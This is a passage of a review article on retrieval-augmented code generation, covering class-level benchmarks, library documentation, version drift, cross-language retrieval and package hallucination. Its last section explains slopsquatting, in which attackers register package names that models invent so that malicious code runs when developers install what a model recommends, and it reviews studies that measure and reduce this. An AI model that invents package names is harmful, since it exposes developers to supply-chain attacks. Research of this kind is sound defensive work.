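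The largest gain was 6.9 points, for DeepSeek-V3 with partial documentation. The researchers estimate that a gain of 4 to 7 points means 0.12 to 0.28 more passing tests per class. They then add the average benefit of documentation and mistakenly conclude that there would be roughly 190 more correct implementations per 1,000 classes. Their calculation actually gives 190 more passing tests, many of which would belong to classes that still fail other tests.

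GPT-5 gained nothing overall from retrieval, with 47 scores improved and 49 worsened. The researchers suggest that the retrieved code may conflict with what the model learned in training, but the changes in its scores are small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the strong models on HumanEval, GPT-5 had room to improve here, because it passed less than a third of the tests on these classes even with full documentation.

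### How a retrieved class changes the errors

With partial documentation, retrieval significantly changed the mix of errors for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Across the three models, attribute errors, where a program tries to use a field or method that an object doesn't have, fell from 639 to 579. Assertion errors, where the code runs but produces a wrong result in a test, fell from 233 to 190. Import errors, where the program can't load a module it names, rose from 2 to 7. Key errors, where it looks up a missing dictionary entry, rose from 11 to 16.

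The researchers' explanation is that models copy dependencies and data structures from the examples without checking that the target has them. Suppose the online shop needs a class that keeps customer records for a limited time. Its settings are a dictionary, `{"lifetime": 3600}`, but the skeleton doesn't mention this:

```python
class CustomerCache:
    def __init__(self, settings):
        pass

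    def get(self, email):
        """Return the record, or None if it has expired."""
        pass
```

Without an example, a model might write `settings.lifetime`. This causes an attribute error, because a dictionary has no such field. The retriever now finds a similar class in an old web application:

```python
from webapp.clock import now

class SessionCache:
    def __init__(self, settings):
        self.lifetime = settings["ttl"]
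        self.items = {}
```

The example correctly shows that settings can be a dictionary and that the class needs somewhere to store its items. But if the model also copies the first line, the program stops with an import error instead of the original attribute error, because the shop has no `webapp` module. Unlike an invented package, the module exists, but only in the other project. If a developer then deletes that line, `settings["ttl"]` causes a key error, because the shop's entry has a different name.

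The researchers call this pattern error substitution, but errors mostly disappeared. Six categories fell by a combined 194 errors, while three rose by a combined 11. The increases also came from single models. GPT-5 went from no import errors to seven, and DeepSeek-V3 went from one key error to twelve, while both kinds became rarer in the other models' code. The seven import errors could come from two or three classes, because one bad import at the top of a file can make every test of a class fail. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they based it on totals and did not trace individual failures back to the examples. The term "substitution" fits GPT-5 best, since its mix of errors changed while its score stayed flat.

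On MBPP, Seddik and colleagues likewise report far fewer assertion errors with retrieval but new references to undefined names, with CodeLlama-7B an exception.

If copied dependencies are the problem, adapting retrieved code before using it should help. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 1,424 components, each stored with its dependencies and tests. A language model rewrites a component to suit the new project, then reruns its tests. On a benchmark where models had to rebuild 522 real Python packages, they scored higher with adapted components than with retrieved code they could only read or code copied in unchanged. The full system raised GPT-5.6-terra's score from 0.318 to 0.513, where 1 matches the original package. Some of that gain comes from the system's repeated testing and repair.

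### Does retrieval fill gaps in documentation?

The significant results were all in the partial-documentation condition, which the researchers explain with a proposed "information gap hypothesis". They argue that retrieved examples are redundant when the model has full documentation, and that without any documentation it has too little guidance to use them. In their account, partial documentation gives the model enough information to understand the examples but omits details that the examples can supply.

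The evidence for this middle "sweet spot" is weak. Retrieval added 4.25 points with partial documentation and 3.58 with none. Averaging the published results for the seven models gives 4.1 and 3.7 instead, which are even closer. Codestral, Qwen 2.5 Coder and GPT-5 gained more from retrieval with no documentation than with partial documentation.

A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in another do not show that the conditions differ. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern, 2006) makes this point, and Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example with two identical experiments. One has a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) of 0.005, usually considered strong evidence, and the other has 0.2,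 usually considered no evidence. Their estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so they differ by about 1.5 standard errors. But the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of each estimate, so the gap is only about 1.1 of its own standard errors, which often happens by chance alone.

In RealClassEval, the correction for multiple tests widened the apparent contrast. Among 21 tests, one or two may look significant by luck, so the researchers adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, separately for each level of documentation. This method is more lenient when several tests in a group have low p-values. It multiplies the second-lowest of seven by 7/2, but the fifth-lowest by only 7/5. DeepSeek-V3 without documentation gained 5.8 points, and its p-value rose from 0.016 to 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Codestral with partial documentation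 gained 5.3 points and counted as significant with an adjusted p-value of 0.030, although its original p-value was higher than DeepSeek-V3's, at about 0.021 (calculated backwards from the adjusted value).

The researchers justify separate corrections by treating each level of documentation as its own question. But their hypothesis compares the levels, and they corrected across all 21 tests when comparing benchmarks. The same procedure here would leave no significant results, with a lowest adjusted p-value of about 0.057. The counts of five, zero and zero are therefore little evidence about documentation. Retrieval may still have had an effect, since most of the changes point the same way.

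Low statistical power adds to the problem. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and the researchers put it mostly below 0.30 with full or no documentation. They accept that they couldn't reliably tell small benefits from noise in the full-documentation condition. They also treat the higher power in the significant comparisons, 0.63 to 0.84, as confirmation that those gains are real. But they calculated power from the observed effects, so these figures add little information beyond the p-values.

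A simpler version of the hypothesis, that retrieval helps less when documentation is complete, has more support. Six of the seven models gained more from retrieval with partial documentation than with full documentation, and the seventh, GPT-5, lost slightly less. A direct test would compare the effect of retrieval on each class at the two documentation levels. The researchers have the scores for this, because every class appears in every condition, but they don't report the comparison.

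Even the simpler version is hard to reconcile with the small effect of documentation. On the new classes without retrieval, cutting the documentation from full to partial lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.8 points, and removing all of it lowered them by 0.9. No model lost more than about 1.5. Making up for a loss of less than one point can't account for a gain of four. Taken at face value, the averages also imply that models with retrieved examples did about two points worse with full documentation than with partial documentation. Complete documentation might interfere with the examples, but with samples this small, it seems more likely that a good part of the pattern is noise.

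### Similar code may be the wrong thing to retrieve

Besides documentation, a class skeleton may lack much more important information. A class in a real project may inherit from another class or receive objects defined in a different file, and two similar classes from unrelated projects can't show what those objects contain.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, compared similar code with information from the project itself. They asked GPT-4o mini to write functions for RepoExec, a benchmark built from real repositories, and measured pass@1:

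| Material added to the request | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6 |
| Five similar snippets from the project | 16.9 |
| Project functions that the solution calls | 25.6 |
| Earlier code in the same file | 29.0 |
| Earlier code and called functions | 37.8 |
| All three | 29.9 |

Similar code barely helped on its own, and it lowered the score by eight points when added to the other material. On a second benchmark, CoderEval, adding similar code cut the score from 36.5 to 19.6 percent. The researchers think the snippets misled the model, since a project often contains no function that does anything like the missing one. In CodeRAG-Bench, where such snippets helped, they usually included a piece of the missing function.

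The researchers used the correct solution both to find similar code and to list the functions that solution calls, which gave each kind of material an unrealistic advantage. A practical version, in which a model describes the functions it is likely to need before searching for them, still reached 34.9 percent on RepoExec. Both models in the study were small and are now old, so newer ones may be less affected by misleading snippets.

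RepoClassBench, the benchmark used in *Natural Language to Class-Level Code Generation by Iterative Tool-Augmented Reasoning over Repository*, keeps each class inside its project. According to *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, models scored 24 to 34 percent on its Python classes at first, and a system that could inspect the project and revise its work added 40 to 54 points. Part of that gain comes from repeated revision rather than retrieval, but the full gain is about ten times the best average gain in RealClassEval.

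### Synthetic scores and real classes

The same seven models did far better on ClassEval, a set of 100 classes that researchers wrote by hand as test problems. They passed 84 to 88 percent of its tests, compared with 25 to 34 percent for the real classes. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the cause, because the models did about as well on the new projects as on the older ones. But that comparison is only a rough check on memorization, since CodeSearchNet stores individual functions and the models may never have seen the older classes whole.

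The researchers tested other explanations for the gap. It remained among classes with few links to other code, and it shrank only slightly when they accounted for how much of each class the tests exercised. Missing project context may still explain part of it, since no model saw the surrounding project. The tests may also explain part of it, because Pynguin derived them from the original code, so a correct class that stores its data under different names could fail them.

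The scoring method makes ClassEval look easier than it is. *RealisticCodeBench* reports that GPT-4, a much older model, got only 37.0 percent of ClassEval's classes entirely right on the first attempt. Artificial tasks can also be hard for newer models. In *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), five models attempted 300 longer classes that an automated process had built by combining code from recent GitHub projects. The classes needed nothing outside Python's standard library. The best model got 84.2 percent of the methods right but only 45.6 percent of the classes, and GPT-5.1 got 27.9 percent of the classes right. In one typical failure, a model stored a value as `_session_id` in one method and looked for `session_id` in another. So coordinating methods is part of the difficulty, even when no project context is missing. Generating whole projects is harder still. In *RealBench*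 (2026), the highest average test pass rate was 19.4 percent.

The RealClassEval researchers didn't test retrieval on ClassEval, so none of this shows that synthetic tasks exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. Their gains on real classes were about as large as those that Seddik and colleagues' block retrieval gave open models on short exercises. But similar gains leave developers with very different failure rates. After a gain of four points on the real classes, models still failed about two thirds of the tests.

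The kinds of failure also differ. On ClassEval, 72 percent of errors were wrong results that a test caught, and less than 5 percent were attribute errors or type errors (using a value of the wrong type). On the new real classes, attribute and type errors made up 69 percent. A retrieval method that improves a model's logic could therefore raise its synthetic score while leaving most real failures in place. A method that supplies the fields and methods of a project's objects might barely change that score, even if it would help a great deal in practice.

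## Documentation and examples for unfamiliar libraries and languages

The 29 problems of ODEX-hard were too few to show whether retrieval helps most with unfamiliar libraries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, using 1,017 functions from four Python libraries. Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas handle tables of data, and Ivy offers one set of commands for several machine-learning libraries. Fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub import each of them, compared with over 5 million for pandas. These libraries are uncommon but not obscure, so the models had probably seen some code that used them.

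### What a page of documentation adds

Each task was a short program with one line missing. For Ivy's `add` function, the model was given two arrays, `[1, 2, 3]` and `[4, 5, 6]`, and the expected result, `[5, 7, 9]`, and had to write the call that produces it. An answer counted as correct if running it gave the expected result. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (7 and 32 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, all small by current standards.

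The table gives the average percentage of tasks that the four models solved. "Five retrieved pages" are the ones BM25 ranked highest, and "right page" is the page for the function the task needs.

| Library | No documentation | Five retrieved pages | Right page | Right page without its example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18 | 59 | 75 | 52 |
| Ibis | 19 | 57 | 74 | 45 |
| GeoPandas | 22 | 63 | 81 | 67 |
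| Ivy | 41 | 76 | 91 | 82 |

Retrieved pages added 34 to 41 points, far more than retrieval added on common libraries in CodeRAG-Bench. For the larger Qwen model, adding the pages changed 45 percent of the tasks from failed to solved and only 4 percent from solved to failed. When a model failed even though the right page was among the five retrieved, it had usually picked a similar function from another page, such as Polars' `ends_with` instead of `starts_with`.

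Part of the gain comes from how Chen and colleagues built the tasks. They copied the example code from each page, deleted one line from the copy and asked the model for that line, but left the complete example on the page. A model given the right page could therefore copy the answer. They did this deliberately, to find the upper limit of what retrieval can do.

They also ran a fairer test on 133 Ivy functions that had more than one example, so that the documentation page showed a different example from the one used to create the task. The right page raised the four models' average success rate from 46 percent without documentation to 74 percent. But BM25 put that page in its top five for only 39 percent of tasks, down from 83 percent in the earlier Ivy test. The study doesn't report how often the models succeeded with these search results. If the wrong pages did no harm, the search results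 would raise the average by about 11 points instead of 28. Ivy is also the easiest of the four libraries, since its functions imitate those of better-known ones.

### Is the example code the part that matters?

The study's best-known conclusion is that example code helps more than the description or the parameter list. Removing the examples from all pages cut the larger Qwen model's score on Polars from 77 to 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent it reached with no documentation. Removing either the description or the parameter list changed scores much less.

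Most of that drop came from the search. The query was the code around the missing line, which the researchers had taken from the example, so BM25 could match it almost word for word. With the examples removed from the pages, BM25 found the right Polars page for 5 percent of tasks, down from 83 percent. Given the right page without its example, the same model solved 59 percent of the Polars tasks, so the description and parameter list alone more than doubled its score.

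In the fairer Ivy test, the examples did more harm than good. The four models averaged 74 percent with the full page and 81 percent after the researchers deleted its example. Nearly all of the difference came from the two weaker models, which solved 14 and 16 more problems without the example. They often copied details that did not suit the task, and even the larger Qwen model sometimes did this. One task needed the setting `'SAME'`, but the model copied `'VALID'` from the page's only example. It got the answer right after the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting.

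An example is very useful when it closely matches the task, and several varied examples are safer than one. The description matters more than the main result suggests, because real requests rarely match a manual's example. Examples still helped the models use Polars when the researchers replaced the code around the gap with a request in English, but those requests were summaries of the examples.

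### Mistakes in the documentation

Chen and colleagues also put errors into the documentation while leaving the libraries unchanged. In one test, they added `func_` to the function's name in the example code, so that `ivy.add` became `ivy.func_add`. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 63 to 10 percent on Ibis and from 58 to 25 percent on Polars, while the larger Qwen model's score fell by only 11 and 4 points. Putting the same error in the description and parameter list instead had little effect on either model for these two libraries, which suggests that models usually follow the example when it differs slightly from the text.

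On pandas, the wrong name in the example lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by only about 1 percent, presumably because the model had already learned the right name. This is a problem for retrieval, because models are best at correcting documentation errors for the libraries whose documentation they least need.

Replacing the name with a synonym usually did less damage than adding the prefix. The researchers suggest that when two names on a page clearly conflict, models use the rest of the page to choose between them. False information about parameters also did less harm in most cases, because Python lets a programmer pass values in order without naming them. It did more harm when a model wrote the parameter names anyway. After the researchers renamed the parameters in the text of the Polars pages, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 57 to 36 percent.

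In each of these tests, the correct name still appeared somewhere on the page. An outdated page would use the old name throughout, so the model would have nothing to check it against. These results therefore probably understate the risk.

### Libraries that change between versions

Suppose the online shop has installed version 2 of its database library, which renamed `fetch_account` to `get_customer`. Depending on its documentation, a model might write any of these lines:

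```python
db.find_customer(email)   # no documentation: a plausible guess
db.get_customer(email)    # documentation for version 2
db.fetch_account(email)   # documentation for version 1
```

Only `get_customer` works. `fetch_account` causes the same kind of error as the guess, even though the model used the documentation correctly.

With a public library, the model may also have learned names from other versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions (those the developers had marked for removal) at rates of 25 to 38 percent. It also points out that a model may not follow correct documentation that conflicts with what it learned in training.

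Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, describe a task that required plotting the distribution of some counts with an old release of seaborn, a charting library. That release draws such plots with `distplot`. GPT-OSS-120B had official documentation in its prompt but called `histplot`, which the installed release did not have. The model used `distplot` when a different system gave it code from the installed library.

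*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of scores with and without documentation. Its 328 problems cover documented changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt stated the required version, and hidden tests checked the answers. In the retrieval runs, the model also received three documents. In a separate experiment without retrieval, a model that failed received the error from one visible test and tried again.

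| Model | No documents (%) | Three retrieved documents (%) | Second try after a test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 61.3 |

Documentation added 6 to 10 points. The models are from 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between columns is still informative. Search limited the gain, finding only about half of the relevant documents, even though the pool held just 536, each relevant to some problem in the benchmark. A second try after seeing the error message helped every model in the table more than documentation did. The message is specific to the line that failed and doesn't have to be retrieved. The two approaches could work together, since the message often contains the name that the model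 needs to look up.

Le-Anh and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains on VersionExec, a benchmark of 316 longer tasks, which they ran with old and new versions of 13 libraries. They compared giving models official documentation with only naming the library and its version in the prompt. With the old versions, documentation changed the scores of three models by −1.2, +2.2 and +0.2 points. With the new versions, it lowered the score of the newest model, Kimi-K2.5, from 44.3 to 40.4 percent. Documentation may have helped less here because many failures were largely unrelated to versions. Of the 737 errors the researchers counted when models had no added context, 413 came from code that ran but gave wrong results.

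Their own system, CrossCoder, retrieves parts of the installed library's source code, and it beat documentation by 2 to 4 points on the old versions. CrossCoder also makes the model plan before it writes, so the source code may not account for the whole gain. Source code has one clear advantage, because the installed copy is always the version that will run. In another of their examples, a model without this code wrote `base_url` for an argument that the installed library called `baseurl`, and the program crashed.

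### Borrowing solutions from another language

A model may be weak in a programming language rather than in a particular library. Python has far more public code than Scala, for example, so a system might retrieve a Python solution to help a model write Scala. *Across Programming Language Silos* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly 14,000 tasks in 13 languages. The study used three models trained on many languages, each with about 7 billion parameters, and two small models trained mainly on Python.

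With retrieved code in the same language, the three multilingual models' average score rose from 57.7 percent to 94.1 percent. But the collection contained a correct solution to every task, so these scores mostly measure copying. This is clear from the Python-focused models, which solved 8 percent of the Go tasks unaided and 83 percent with retrieval. They are very unlikely to have learned Go from three retrieved documents.

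Retrieval across languages is a better test, because the model must at least translate the solution. The multilingual models gained 11.7 points on average. The Python-focused models gained 1.0 point and did 4.6 points worse on Python tasks, where code in other languages seems to have interfered with their existing Python ability. Even the 11.7-point gain is optimistic, since a real collection will rarely contain a solution to the same problem in any language.

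The source language mattered a lot. Java solutions raised the multilingual models' scores by 16.1 points on average, compared with 8.3 for Python and 3.3 for PHP. The five most helpful source languages were Java, C#, C++, Go and Swift, which all check the types of values before a program runs. The three least helpful, Python, Ruby and PHP, do not require this. This may be because explicit types make a solution easier to translate, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation, and Perl and Scala don't fit the pattern. Closely related languages also helped each other. For example, JavaScript solutions added 28.3 points on tasks in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added.

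### Tampered solutions

Zhu and colleagues then altered the retrieved Python and Java code by reversing logical tests, removing branches, introducing syntax errors, or changing names and constants. The table shows how the multilingual models performed on 164 problems when the researchers put a solution directly into the prompt instead of searching for one. "Logic reversed" means changes such as replacing "equal" with "not equal". The rows for other languages are averages.

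| Solution in the prompt | Language of the task | No solution (%) | Intact solution (%) | Logic reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 59.4 | 92.5 | 44.9 |
| Python | Four others | 54.3 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| Java | Java | 61.8 | 98.8 | 45.5 |
| Java | Four others | 53.7 | 69.4 | 51.3 |

Tampering with the retrieved code lowered same-language scores by about 50 points and cross-language scores by 14 to 18. Zhu and colleagues conclude that retrieval across languages is more robust. This is partly true, but cross-language retrieval had also raised scores much less. Compared with no retrieval, tampered code lowered scores by 14 to 16 points within a language and by 2 to 6 points when the models had to translate it from another language.

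Syntax errors usually did less harm than reversed logic, probably because a model can recognise and repair a misspelled keyword, whereas a reversed comparison looks like normal code. The researchers also counted 3,520 cases in which a model failed without retrieval and with the intact code, but succeeded with the tampered code. They suggest that broken syntax may make a model focus on the logic. But any change to the prompt gives a model another chance to get the answer right, so some of these successes were probably luck.

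### Retrieved and fixed examples in Solidity

*Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* compared relevant examples with arbitrary ones in Solidity, the blockchain language mentioned earlier. Three models of about 7 billion parameters wrote whole contracts from short descriptions. In one condition, every prompt contained the same randomly chosen contracts. In another, BM25 picked contracts with descriptions similar to the request. The researchers also fine-tuned the models, training them further on 4,376 contracts and their descriptions. Scores are BLEU, the measure of textual overlap, and each example condition is shown with the number of examples that scored best.

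| Model | No examples | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 8.0 | 22.2 | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 12.1 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 18.8 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 36.0 |

Fixed examples accounted for 14 of the 16 points CodeLlama gained, so it mainly needed an example of what a Solidity contract looks like, and almost any contract was enough. Qwen2.5-Coder already wrote passable Solidity and gained nearly four times as much from relevant examples as from random ones. Some of the retrieved examples may have been near copies of the target, though, because developers often clone contracts.

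CodeLlama was the only model to benefit from a third retrieved example. The researchers argue that newer models pick up a pattern from fewer examples, while a weaker model benefits from seeing it again. They also argue that after two or three examples the prompt becomes too long and distracting, since the average contract is over 1,700 tokens long. The results fit this explanation only loosely, because DeepSeek-Coder scored below CodeLlama with examples but did not benefit from a third. CodeLlama did best with two examples when they were fixed rather than retrieved, which suggests that a third contract helps only if it is relevant enough to justify the extra length.

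None of these scores shows that the contracts work, so a higher BLEU score is of little use to a developer who needs a working one. In preliminary tests, almost nothing the models wrote from prompts compiled, with or without retrieved examples, so the researchers systematically checked only the fine-tuned models. Of the contracts the best fine-tuned model produced, 31 percent compiled. Some of the failures came from missing files rather than bad code.

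### When the model can read the source code

Documentation for an unfamiliar library helps if the search finds the right page, the page matches the installed version, and the model adapts the example instead of copying it. Its value also depends on what else the model can read. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) tested whether documentation helped agents fix reported faults in ten repositories. When the agents had the source code, they did no better with compact documentation or retrieved context than with the fault report alone. A separate check confirmed that the experiment could detect a real improvement.

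*Code-QA-Bench* (2026) supports the same conclusion for questions about well-known Python libraries. Even on a set of questions written so that the answers depended on documentation, access to the code raised scores by 0.23 on average, and adding documentation raised them by only another 0.07. Documentation mostly supplied details that code does not reveal, such as the reasons for a design or a warning that a function will be removed. Answering questions is a different task from writing programs, but the result suggests that much of what a manual contains can be worked out from the code.

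However, reading the source does not always make a model good at using a library. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) studied private libraries, where a model can't rely on memory. A model given retrieved usage examples did better than the unaided model on all 16 measures, but a model fine-tuned on synthetic examples for the same library did better still on all 16. Even giving a model the documentation and source code of exactly the functions it needed, which rules out search errors, did not consistently match fine-tuning.

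Fine-tuning also did better in the Solidity study, so the extra training may be worthwhile for a stable library or language that a team uses constantly. But if a library changes every few months, a fine-tuned model can go out of date just as the original did, while a search index only needs the new pages added.

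## Invented package and function names

A model that doesn't know a library may guess the names of its functions or make up the library itself. Most programs rely on packages, bundles of other people's code that developers download from public registries with a single command, such as `pip install`. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package hallucination is a reference to a package that the registry doesn't have. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked for a tool to draw a diagram of an existing database, recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`, which does not exist on npm.

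### How an invented name becomes an attack

If a model invents a package name that nobody has published, the install command fails and the developer loses a minute or two. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can ask a popular model ordinary programming questions, note the packages it makes up, and publish malicious code under those names. When the model later gives another developer one of those names, the install command works and the attacker's code runs on that developer's machine. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker needs no special access to the model or the victim, and Churilov spent only an estimated $1,160 to collect about 200,000 answers.

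The attack works best if models repeat the same invented names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none of them for 39 percent. An attacker can find the names that recur reliably by repeating the prompt.

### How often models invent packages

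The same study, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is the standard measurement of how often code models invent packages. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7 percent did not exist. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2 percent for OpenAI's models and 21.7 percent for open models.

The researchers got most of these names by asking each model which packages its code needed and which ones the task called for. They could not rely on the code alone because only 7 percent of the outputs contained install commands, and an `import` line names a module, which can have a different name from its package. The 19.7 percent is best read as the error rate when a developer asks a model what to install.

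Churilov put the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and checked the package names they gave against the live registries that November. The rates of invented names ranged from 3.63 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.80 percent, so the old gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among leading models. Churilov concludes that the 2026 models were about as good as the best of 2024. The comparison with 2024 is loose, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines without asking the models follow-up questions. Newer models have come out since.

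All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could use one malicious package to reach users of several companies' models.

Neither study tested coding agents, which can search for a package and run the install command themselves. An agent should be able to recover from a name that nobody has registered, because it will see the installation fail. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error.

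### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning compared

Spracklen and colleagues tested three remedies on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, one of the better open models in their study, and CodeLlama-7B, one of the worst. The first five rows show the percentage of named packages that did not exist. The last two show how fine-tuning affected the models' ability to write working code.

| | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeLlama |
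|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.14 | 26.28 |
| Retrieval | 12.24 | 13.40 |
| Self-checking | 13.04 | 25.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66 | 10.27 |
| All three | 2.40 | 9.32 |
| HumanEval pass@1 before fine-tuning | 51.4 | 19.6 |
| HumanEval pass@1 after fine-tuning | 25.3 | 16.4 |

For retrieval, the researchers took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had a model write questions that each package could help answer. This gave them 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". The system then added the five closest matches to each prompt. Invented names fell by about a quarter for DeepSeek-Coder and by half for CodeLlama.

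In self-checking, the model classifies each package it has named as valid or invalid. If it rejects one, it generates a new answer without that package, up to five times. This barely helped CodeLlama, which tends to classify almost any package as valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder did better in a separate test, each detecting its own invented packages with over 75 percent accuracy. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) reports a larger gain from a similar method. Asking models to confirm that each package existed cut the rate of invented packages from 7.48 to 3.63 percent.

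Fine-tuning reduced invented names the most, but it halved DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score. The researchers had trained the models on 560,000 answers from the first experiment, after removing the invented packages. These answers were lists of packages rather than programs, which probably explains the lower score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in *PackMonitor* and found that CodeLlama's score fell proportionally more, from 18.3 to 4.3 percent, than DeepSeek-Coder's, which fell from 72.6 to 45.7 percent. The fine-tuned models also often failed to follow formatting instructions.

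This fine-tuning used a list of registered packages to select which names to keep, and trained the models to imitate what was left. It was not RLHF, because nobody compared or rated the models' answers, and the training involved no reward model or reinforcement learning. The drop to 2.66 percent is therefore not evidence that human feedback would reduce invented packages.

### Training on the names alone

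Fine-tuning does not have to do this much harm. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) describe adaptive unlearning, which aims to change only how a model names packages. The model answers a prompt, and the system looks up each package in a copy of the PyPI list. Training then makes the registered names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the likelihood of all other words close to what it was. For the invented names, it uses only the part of the DPO loss that deals with rejected answers. The labels come from the registry, so this isn't human feedback either.

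In an early version, the researchers gave the other words no training signal, and the model's coding ability fell badly. The corrected version cut the rate of invented packages from 21.23 to 2.56 percent for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 27.75 to 6.13 percent for a 16-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 67.0 to 68.6 percent, while the larger model's fell from 77.4 to 73.2 percent.

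The test was fairly easy, however, because the 40 test prompts were variants of the 20 training prompts. The system also reworded the prompts during training, which helped considerably. Without rewording, the rate stayed at 10.7 percent. The results show that the effect survives a change of wording, but they are much weaker evidence that it extends to different kinds of tasks.

### The Rust results, and a problem with the count

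Retrieval had a much smaller effect in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026). Crates are packages for Rust, a programming language used for software such as operating systems and browsers. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, attempted 2,794 tasks. The researchers counted 22.23 percent of the crates in the resulting code as nonexistent, ranging from 16.18 percent for Gemini to 26.90 percent for Claude.

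The researchers then tried two remedies on the three open models. For retrieval, they added to the prompt the five most relevant of the 10,000 most-downloaded crates, along with a list of ten standard-library modules that models often mistook for crates. The standard library comes with the language, so it needs no download. For self-checking, they asked the model to verify each crate's exact name and to answer again if it found a fake.

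| Model | No remedy (%) | Retrieval (%) | Self-checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.92 | 20.00 (−1.92) | 18.66 (−3.26) |
| OpenCoder | 19.28 | 18.32 (−0.96) | 17.06 (−2.22) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.07 | 20.41 (+0.34) | 17.76 (−2.31) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that simple prompt changes are not enough to solve the problem. They found that 45.47 percent of the names counted as invented were real standard-library modules, and they suggest that models apply import conventions from languages such as Python, where modules and packages look alike.

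But some of this code may have been correct. The researchers' parser treats the first part of an expression like `tokio::spawn` as the name of a crate, which is right for `tokio`. Consider this program:

```rust
use std::thread;

fn main() {
    thread::spawn(|| println!("hello"));
}
```

The first line imports the `thread` module from the standard library, so the call below it is valid. A parser that checks only the call would report a nonexistent crate called `thread`, which is the most common "invented" name in the study. The description of the parser doesn't mention a check for an earlier `use` line. Other names on the researchers' lists look even less like crates. `myenum` is probably a type defined in the program, and `tu32` and `thashset` look like ordinary Rust types with an extra "t" in front. The researchers acknowledge that their parser may sometimes mistake other names for crates.

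If this happened often, the true rate is well below 22 percent. It would also explain why model size made almost no difference: the rate was 20.41 percent for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 20.07 percent for one with 32 billion. Retrieving a list of crates can't fix working code that was wrongly counted as an error, so retrieval's small effect may partly result from how errors were counted. Self-checking may have had an unfair advantage because its prompt told models to write `std::` in front of standard-library names, which would lower the count even for programs that already worked.

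Invented crates are also less dangerous than invented Python packages. Rust downloads a crate only if the developer lists it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`, so a made-up name in the code usually just stops the program from building.

### Why a list of real names is not enough

Retrieval adds package names to the prompt, which makes the model more likely to write those names, but it can still write any other name. The retrieved names also cover only a tiny part of the registry. If none of the five retrieved packages does the job, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, as it would without retrieval.

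The suggestions can also lead a model to name more packages overall. Liu and colleagues tested retrieval on five models with 1,000 prompts each. DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages fell by almost a third, from 8.39 to 5.77 percent, but the number fell only from 155 to 132 because the model named 2,288 packages instead of 1,847. For Llama 3, the rate dropped slightly while the number rose from 80 to 85. All five models invented fewer packages with self-checking than with retrieval, although they also named fewer packages in total.

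A model may also choose the right software but give the wrong package name. Python programs load Google's Protocol Buffers with `import google.protobuf`, but the package to install is called `protobuf`. Liu and colleagues describe a model that suggested installing `google-protobuf`. A list of packages helps here only if it includes `protobuf` and the model connects that name with the import name. Researchers can also confuse import names with package names. In an earlier version of Churilov's study, 26 of the names that all five models had supposedly invented came from correct import statements.

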